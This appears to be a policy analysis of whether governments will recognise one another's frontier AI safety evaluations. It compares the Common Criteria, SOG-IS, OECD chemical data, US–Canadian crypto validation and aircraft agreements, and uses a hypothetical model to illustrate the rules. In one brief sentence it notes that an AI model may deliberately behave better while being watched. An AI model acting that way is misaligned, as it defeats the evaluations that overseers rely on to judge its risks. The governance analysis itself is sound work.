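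Article 39 does not cover the models that frontier evaluations test, because the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter that has no notified bodies or certificates. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with up-to-date methods and try to make them misbehave. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

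If UK AISI tested an American model and found that it gave little help with cyberattacks, the developer could include this finding in the documents it sends to the AI Office, which could find it persuasive. But the Act does not oblige the AI Office to accept the finding, even if Britain and the EU concluded an agreement under Article 39, so any reliance on it would be voluntary. The same would apply to a result from CAISI.

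The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The code does not reserve the work for European organisations, so an American or British evaluator could do it.

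That makes the code more open to foreign testers than most national arrangements. But the developer picks the evaluator and remains responsible for the assessment, and the AI Office judges whether the developer has kept its commitments. A British evaluator's report would count as evidence from a contractor, and a British authority's trust in the evaluator would give it no extra weight.

The network's guidance notes that Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and to be valid both within the test and in the real world. Unlike in the CCRA, the developer must ensure reproducibility, and doing so does not earn recognition from another government.

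### A study of 24 countries

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published a wider comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. A group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. They scored public information up to the end of August on 22 indicators in six areas, including law and institutions, technical safety and international cooperation.

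Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation but were weaker on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy risky models, securing data and supply chains, or reporting incidents and near misses. The group also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

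These results concern readiness, and a country can have an institute that has never tested a frontier model. A government may also have run secret tests that a study of public information would miss. The group warns against reading the scores as a ranking.

Two of its recommendations would prepare countries for recognition. The group wants them to coordinate their evaluations, so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it, and their verification, so that outsiders can check whether developers keep their safety commitments. If this work has yet to be done, few of the 24 countries can certify a frontier model in a way that another could accept without looking at the evidence. The project did bring together people from both sides of a political divide. Its leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, and its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution.

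### Proposals for shared checks

Several governments called for common rules in the autumn of 2026. Canada's AI minister convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models opened at the UN General Assembly. Canada's prime minister signed it. This is probably the appeal described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In that appeal, more than 20 leaders, including figures from Finland and Norway, asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed body to oversee frontier models.

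Such a body would go further than recognition. If it ran the tests or set binding standards, countries would rely on it, much as NATO members rely on SECAN for cipher equipment, and would have less need to judge each other's institutes. But it would need access to unreleased models, and the events of September suggest that the American government would want a say in granting it.

Governments also continue to make smaller agreements. In November, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI, including security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway has no AI institute in the international network, so the agreement connects it to one of the few governments with long experience of testing frontier models.

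The most ambitious British proposal is the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can notice and step in when it goes wrong.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
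3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle calls for independent checks but does not specify who the experts are, who appoints them or whether a check in one country counts in another. G20 members could all accept it and still require every developer to be tested separately in each country, or they could build on it by agreeing to accept one another's experts. That second option would be much harder to agree on than anything the present network has attempted, because the G20 includes both the United States and China.

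Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies for independent evaluation of their models. This could be the quickest way for a country without its own testers to get an opinion that does not come from the developer or the developer's government. It would depend on British access to the models, which developers still grant voluntarily. UK AISI is to publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

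## What the Common Criteria pattern predicts for dangerous-capability evaluations

If the G20 countries agree in 2027 that independent experts should check AI developers, they will still have to decide whose experts count abroad. The history of IT security certificates supports a forecast about this. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments recognise a foreign evaluation only if they could repeat the work themselves, or if they have observed the other country's evaluators closely enough to trust them.
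2. Most governments can neither repeat nor observe the deepest dangerous-capability evaluations.
3. Governments want much the same from AI tests as from IT security tests. They would like to avoid duplicate work, but they also want to protect their secrets and have the final say on their own security.
4. Agreements with many members will therefore leave out the deepest dangerous-capability evaluations.

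The claim about who can repeat or observe these tests rests mostly on documented facts. The claims about when governments grant recognition and what they want are inferences, because governments rarely give their reasons in the agreements. The last step of the argument is a prediction.

### Objections to the argument

The CCRA's consuming participants accept foreign certificates without repeating or observing the work, which seems to contradict the idea that governments must be able to do one or the other. They can accept them because the issuers have shadowed one another, so someone with the right skills has observed the work. A government without evaluators also gives up little by accepting a foreign certificate, since its alternative is often no evaluation at all.

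So the claim holds best for governments that have their own testers. Governments without testers may well accept a British biology test that the United States would not accept without seeing the evidence. But they would have little choice, and Britain would not have to promise them anything in return.

Most governments cannot repeat or observe the tests, but this could change because access is partly a political choice. The British and American institutes tested unreleased models together in 2024. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways of showing secrets to outsiders, such as letting a few members of an audit team read documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over. Governments could use the same methods for foreign observers. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, any government with enough computing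 power and skilled staff can test it.

Open-weight models are an exception, although governments have less need of recognition for them because they can run their own tests. For unreleased models, these methods would give access to only a few people, and both the developer and its government would have to approve them. In September 2026 American officials asked companies to withhold new models even from Britain, America's closest testing partner. Most governments are much further from getting access than Britain was.

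Governments may also have a stronger common interest in accurate AI tests than they had in accurate firewall tests, because a pandemic caused with the help of an AI model would not stay in one country.

Governments share an interest in avoiding disaster, but that mostly gives them a reason to pass on warnings. Suppose British testers find that a model helps with making a pathogen. Canada can act on the warning without recognising the British assessment, and if the testers are wrong, Canada has taken an unnecessary precaution. If they find that the model does not help, Canada can rely on the result only if it trusts that they tried hard enough. Recognition therefore matters mainly for reassuring results, where a mistake could be disastrous. Higher stakes will probably make governments quicker to share warnings and slower to accept reassuring results from abroad.

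There is also less commercial pressure to recognise AI assessments. Vendors pushed for recognition of security certificates because agencies would not buy products without them, while few governments require a certificate for an AI model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI companies would also prefer the national institutes to harmonise their tests to some degree. That preference is much weaker than the demand from firewall vendors was.

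Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion relies heavily on one arrangement. It relies mainly on that arrangement's exclusion of secret reports, since the EAL2 ceiling concerns the depth of evaluation, not hazard. The comparison below shows that other fields, including encryption modules, chemicals and aircraft, have set different limits on recognition.

### Five predictions for the period to 2030

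These predictions assume that several governments sign an agreement on recognising AI assessments by the end of 2030. If none do, most of the predictions will remain untested.

Wide recognition will cover company procedures and routine tests. An audit of who can copy a model's weights leaves documents and interview notes that another auditor can recheck. Company procedures also change more slowly than models, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments for governance and safety culture, but continuous automated monitoring for fast-changing things such as a model's behaviour. Routine benchmarks are easy to rerun. The British–Canadian plan for compatible security standards is slight evidence for this prediction. Stronger evidence would be five or more governments accepting a single audit of how a developer protects its models. The prediction would be wrong if an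 agreement with many members began by recognising test results on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Governments will reserve the right to disregard foreign results for national security uses, because a state that relies on a wrong result suffers the harm and the clause is easy to include. Both the CCRA and the 2010 SOG-IS text contain an exception for classified uses, so finding one in an AI agreement would prove little, though its wording would be informative. The existing exception covers only one use of a product. With AI, the concern is often what the model can do, whoever uses it, so governments will probably want an exception for any model with serious cyber or biological abilities. A clause limited to classified uses would count against that guess, and an agreement with no exception at all, signed by Britain or the United States, would refute the whole prediction.

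Small groups will go further in narrow areas, once they have shared test methods and observed one another. SOG-IS already works this way for smart cards. In ANSSI's agreement on fixed-time evaluations, the French and German certifiers likewise committed to a common approach, set out in an annex. For AI, the most likely area seems to be testing safeguards against biological misuse, because attackers' costs can be measured and developers can fix what testers find.

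The clearest sign would be an institute that stops running a test because an ally already runs it. That would show that it relies on the ally, whereas a joint report shows only that two institutes worked together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers this kind of specialisation, with one institute concentrating on the inner workings of models and another on how much models help people acquire biological skills. If a group has exchanged staff and methods for several years and every member still repeats every test, the mechanism is weaker than SOG-IS suggests.

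Allies will repeat or share secret tests instead of recognising certificates for them. A certificate for a secret biology test would reveal either too much or almost nothing. An ally with cleared staff has better options, since it can read the evidence, send people to the test or run its own. Britain and the United States already do this together, so further joint tests would be only weak evidence for this prediction. The prediction would fail if a government with its own testers publicly accepted an ally's secret verdict without seeing the evidence.

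Recognition limits will tighten as membership grows, because every new issuer adds laboratories that the others have to trust. Both the CCRA and SOG-IS lowered their limits as they gained issuers.

This is the weakest of the predictions, because it rests on two cases and on inferred motives. Growth in membership alone has no such effect. The CCRA has gained ten members since 2014. When Cyprus joined in 2025, Common Criteria welcomed the addition as good for the arrangement's "longevity and strength", and the ceiling did not change. Most of the new members only accept certificates. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* counted 17 issuing schemes in 2021, only one fewer than in 2026. The prediction should therefore cover only countries that issue assessments. It would be wrong if an AI agreement admitted five new issuers and widened its scope at the same time.

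### One model under three sets of rules

Canada's institute assesses a new model from Larch, a hypothetical Canadian developer, and issues a report with four parts. Auditors examined how Larch protects the model's weights. Specialists spent four weeks attacking the safeguards against biological misuse. The institute ran a set of public benchmarks. In a secret study, volunteers attempted laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.

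Canada belongs to a CCRA-type arrangement of twenty countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Kenya. Canada, Japan and three other countries also form a SOG-IS-type group that has agreed on confidential methods for attacking safeguards. Britain has promised to carry out second evaluations for Canada.

| Part of the report | CCRA-type rules (twenty countries) | SOG-IS-type rules (five countries) | Second evaluation by Britain |
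|---|---|---|---|
| Company security practice | Members recognise the standard checks, and count deeper ones as standard | Members recognise deeper checks, up to a higher general limit | Britain can reuse the Canadian work or interview staff again |
| Safeguard tests | Members count the four weeks of attacks as a short scripted test | Members recognise the result in full | Britain attacks the safeguards itself |
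| Public benchmarks | Members recognise the results | Members recognise the results | Britain reruns a sample |
| Secret biology test | Outside the arrangement | Outside, unless the group can publish a useful summary | Britain receives the model and the test material, and reaches its own verdict |

Kenya's health ministry wants to use the model in clinics and can rely on the benchmarks and the standard security checks. It may also believe the result of the four-week attack at its own risk, but it learns nothing about the biology test.

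A Japanese regulator can rely on all the safeguard work, but Japan's defence ministry can still reject the entire report for use on a secret network. Germany is not in the smaller group, so it is in the same position as Kenya, however good its laboratories are.

After the second evaluation, Britain and Canada each have an opinion on the biology test. Germany gains nothing from this unless the three governments have agreed that two national evaluations are enough for everyone, as EU members have for cipher equipment. Even without such an agreement, British officials could warn their German colleagues privately.

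Under Article 7 of the SOG-IS agreement, a certification body whose certificate goes beyond what other members recognise may use the agreement's mark only if it also states the recognised level and domain. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for Larch to advertise its whole report as internationally recognised.

Two weeks later, Larch gives the model a web-search tool. The company's security practices have not changed, so that part of the report is still valid. The safeguard tests need repeating. If the biology study found that the model helped the volunteers, that result presumably still holds, but a finding of no help may not. Somebody has to tell the twenty governments relying on the report which parts are no longer valid.

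### Encryption modules, chemicals and aircraft

The CCRA is one precedent among several, and governments have handled the same problem differently in other fields.

The United States and Canada jointly issue certificates for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that perform encryption, rather than recognising each other's. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the programme, which NIST and what is now the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced in July 1995. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the two agencies act as a single validation authority. The test standard turns each security requirement into a statement that must be true of the module, then specifies what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do to check it. This leaves much less to the evaluator's judgement than an EAL4 evaluation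 does.

The two countries validate products jointly at all four of the programme's security levels. But if either country's law prevents a product's details from crossing the border, that country's agency validates the product alone. For modules under American arms-export rules (ITAR), the laboratory sends its report only to NIST, only NIST staff review it, and the space for the Canadian signature reads "Not Applicable – ITAR". The public entry omits the module's name. The validated modules protect sensitive but unclassified information, so the two governments had already left out the hardest cases.

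In other cases, one agency may validate a module alone and give the other the certificate to sign. The second agency then signs for work it has not reviewed, which seems to conflict with the claim that governments must repeat or observe an evaluation. But thirty years of joint reviews probably count as observation, and the manual treats these cases as rare.

Chemical safety offers a precedent with far more members, the Mutual Acceptance of Data system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under an OECD decision of 1981, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, other members have to accept the data "for assessment purposes". According to the OECD, its 38 members and seven non-member countries take part, which saves about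 €309 million a year and reduces animal testing.

Under the OECD approach, governments accept one another's data. A German regulator cannot demand that a company repeat a Brazilian study, but it can read the study and decide that the chemical is too dangerous for Germany. The CCRA works almost the other way round, since governments accept the verdict. The OECD approach would suit AI benchmarks well because governments have no common threshold for how much ability is too much. They could accept one another's recorded test runs and still disagree about the threshold.

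The OECD's system is also broader than the first step of the argument would suggest, since it covers 45 countries and has no ceiling on the depth of a study. However, it still depends on repeatable methods and observation. The guidelines fix the methods, and every ten years the OECD evaluates on site each country's programme for monitoring its laboratories. Good Laboratory Practice arose in the 1970s, partly in response to fraudulent safety tests in the United States, according to *35 years of GLP in Germany* (2026), a communication from BfR, the German institute for risk assessment.

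The system for recognising chemical tests would work badly for a secret biology test, because the receiving government needs the data. An AI model may also change after the test or deliberately behave better while someone is watching, which a chemical cannot do.

Aircraft regulators grade their reliance by risk. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, a web page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes three routes for an aircraft or part that the other side's regulator has approved:

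- The approval counts at home without any further work.
- The home regulator issues its own approval, but does no technical review.
- The home regulator examines some parts itself, under a work plan based on risk.

EASA also publishes a list of subjects it considers sensitive. If an American project affects a subject in the first part of the list, the regulators remove it from their "Basic" category. EASA added multicore processors to the list in one revision, so the limit on recognition changes with the technology, while the CCRA has kept the same ceiling since 2014.

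This approach could work well for AI. A second government might accept a foreign assessment of a slightly improved model, but do its own assessment when the model can do something new, such as running laboratory equipment. It would need its own testers, as EASA has its own engineers. It would also have to be told about the new ability, the step at which the aircraft system failed.

| Precedent | What the other government accepts | What makes it work | Part of an AI assessment it suits |
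|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA | A verdict, up to a fixed depth | Public reports and written criteria | Audits of company security |
| US–Canadian validation | A verdict it helped to reach | Two close partners, exact test steps, evidence both may see | Joint tests of safeguards and cyber abilities |
| OECD data system | Test data, without the conclusion | Fixed methods, inspected laboratories, data that is safe to hand over | Public benchmarks |
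| Aircraft agreement | Approvals, with extra review of risky parts | Experts on both sides and honest notice of what is new | Updates to a model already tested |

Recognition depends most on whether the evidence can leave the country. If it can, governments can accept the data and judge for themselves, so they need to trust each other much less. The next most important factor is whether testers follow a fixed method, because without one a large group cannot know that two results mean the same thing. The number of governments also matters, since forty-five cannot run an office together as two can.

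A secret biology test fails on the first two counts, because its evidence is hazardous and its result depends on the testers' skill. None of the four precedents suits it well. The EU's second evaluation of cipher equipment is closer, because only one other authority has to see the secret. So the rival precedents weaken the claim that recognition of AI assessments must be shallow, but they support the narrower claim that recognition will leave out the secret tests.

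### Should governments test twice?

If the predictions are right, the widely recognised part of an AI assessment may matter least for catastrophic risk. A model from a well-run company could have excellent benchmark results and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A recognised report might do harm if buyers and ministers took it to mean that the model was safe in general, or if developers put their effort into the parts recognised abroad. Audits of company security are an exception, because a widely recognised audit that made a model's weights harder to steal would also reduce catastrophic risk.

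One advantage of leaving the dangerous tests to national governments is that a second team may catch what the first missed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without a second team. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The American regulator, the FAA, had certified the aircraft, and EASA had validated that approval under the bilateral agreement.

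EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the agency's engineers had concentrated on the new features pointed out to them, such as the engine and the cockpit displays. MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" as either new or critical. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced European involvement in American projects, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

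After the crashes, EASA reassessed the flight-control system from scratch and did its own test flights. Over more than twenty months it found problems beyond MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, without a command, and the wiring broke existing rules on separation. EASA doubled the half second that Boeing had allowed for pilots to notice certain autopilot failures near the ground. In the simulator, some failures had different results from those Boeing had recorded. EASA also prohibited one kind of precision approach because the tests did not fully support it. Aviation Today (2021) reported that Ky told the parliament EASA would take a larger part in future American projects.

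This is good evidence that an independent review can find serious errors, but weaker evidence for routine duplicate testing. EASA had covered the wiring rules in its original validation and still missed the fault. Reviewers found it later, when they had far more time and knew how two aircraft had crashed. A second team testing an AI model before release would have a few weeks and no accident to learn from.

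Recognition can also spread a dishonest result. In February 2020, BfR (2020) reported that media had accused LPT, a German laboratory, of manipulating safety studies. Under the OECD system, regulators in dozens of countries might have had to accept such studies. Some of LPT's work concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, and the European officials assessing it announced through the Dutch pesticide authority, Ctgb (2020), that they would reject the laboratory's studies if fraud were proven or serious doubts arose. Fraud was only suspected at that point. The case shows how widely a bad study could be accepted, and that governments can withdraw their acceptance of foreign data.

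The first argument against duplicate testing is its cost. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, 46% of the people surveyed thought that the countries where they sold products did not recognise each other's certificates enough. One complained that American certificates stayed on the list for two years and Canadian ones for five. For AI, lost time and the risk of leaks are bigger problems than the expense. Skilled testers are scarce, and each additional government that tests an unreleased model is another place from which the model or the test questions could leak.

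Repeating a test also catches fewer errors than you would expect from the number of tests, as the EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips showed. Five AI institutes that ask the same questions with the same software will mostly confirm each other's mistakes.

Political pressure can also affect whether a country insists on its own tests. The FAA and EASA had given the American company Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to finish tests on ice in the fuel systems of two business jets, according to ch-aviation, but Canada refused to do the same. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian-built aircraft unless Canada approved Gulfstream's. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026) reports that Canada certified the two jets on 23 February, and Newsday adds that it did so despite the concerns about ice. A Canadian minister had already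 described the process as well underway, so the threat may only have hastened it. But the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, could make similar threats over AI assessments, and a country might then recognise American tests that it had never observed and did not trust.

Duplicate testing looks worthwhile for a few tests, mainly those for biological and cyber abilities in the most capable models, and wasteful for benchmarks and company audits. A second team would usually be enough, if it used its own methods and did not see the first team's results until it had finished. The developer should also have to tell the second team what is new about the model, since that is where EASA's first review went wrong.

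The cost of a second biology or cyber test would be modest. If each cost as much as the highest estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-1 audit, ten a year would cost $6 million. Finding a second group of specialists with security clearance and persuading a developer to wait for them would be harder than paying for the tests.
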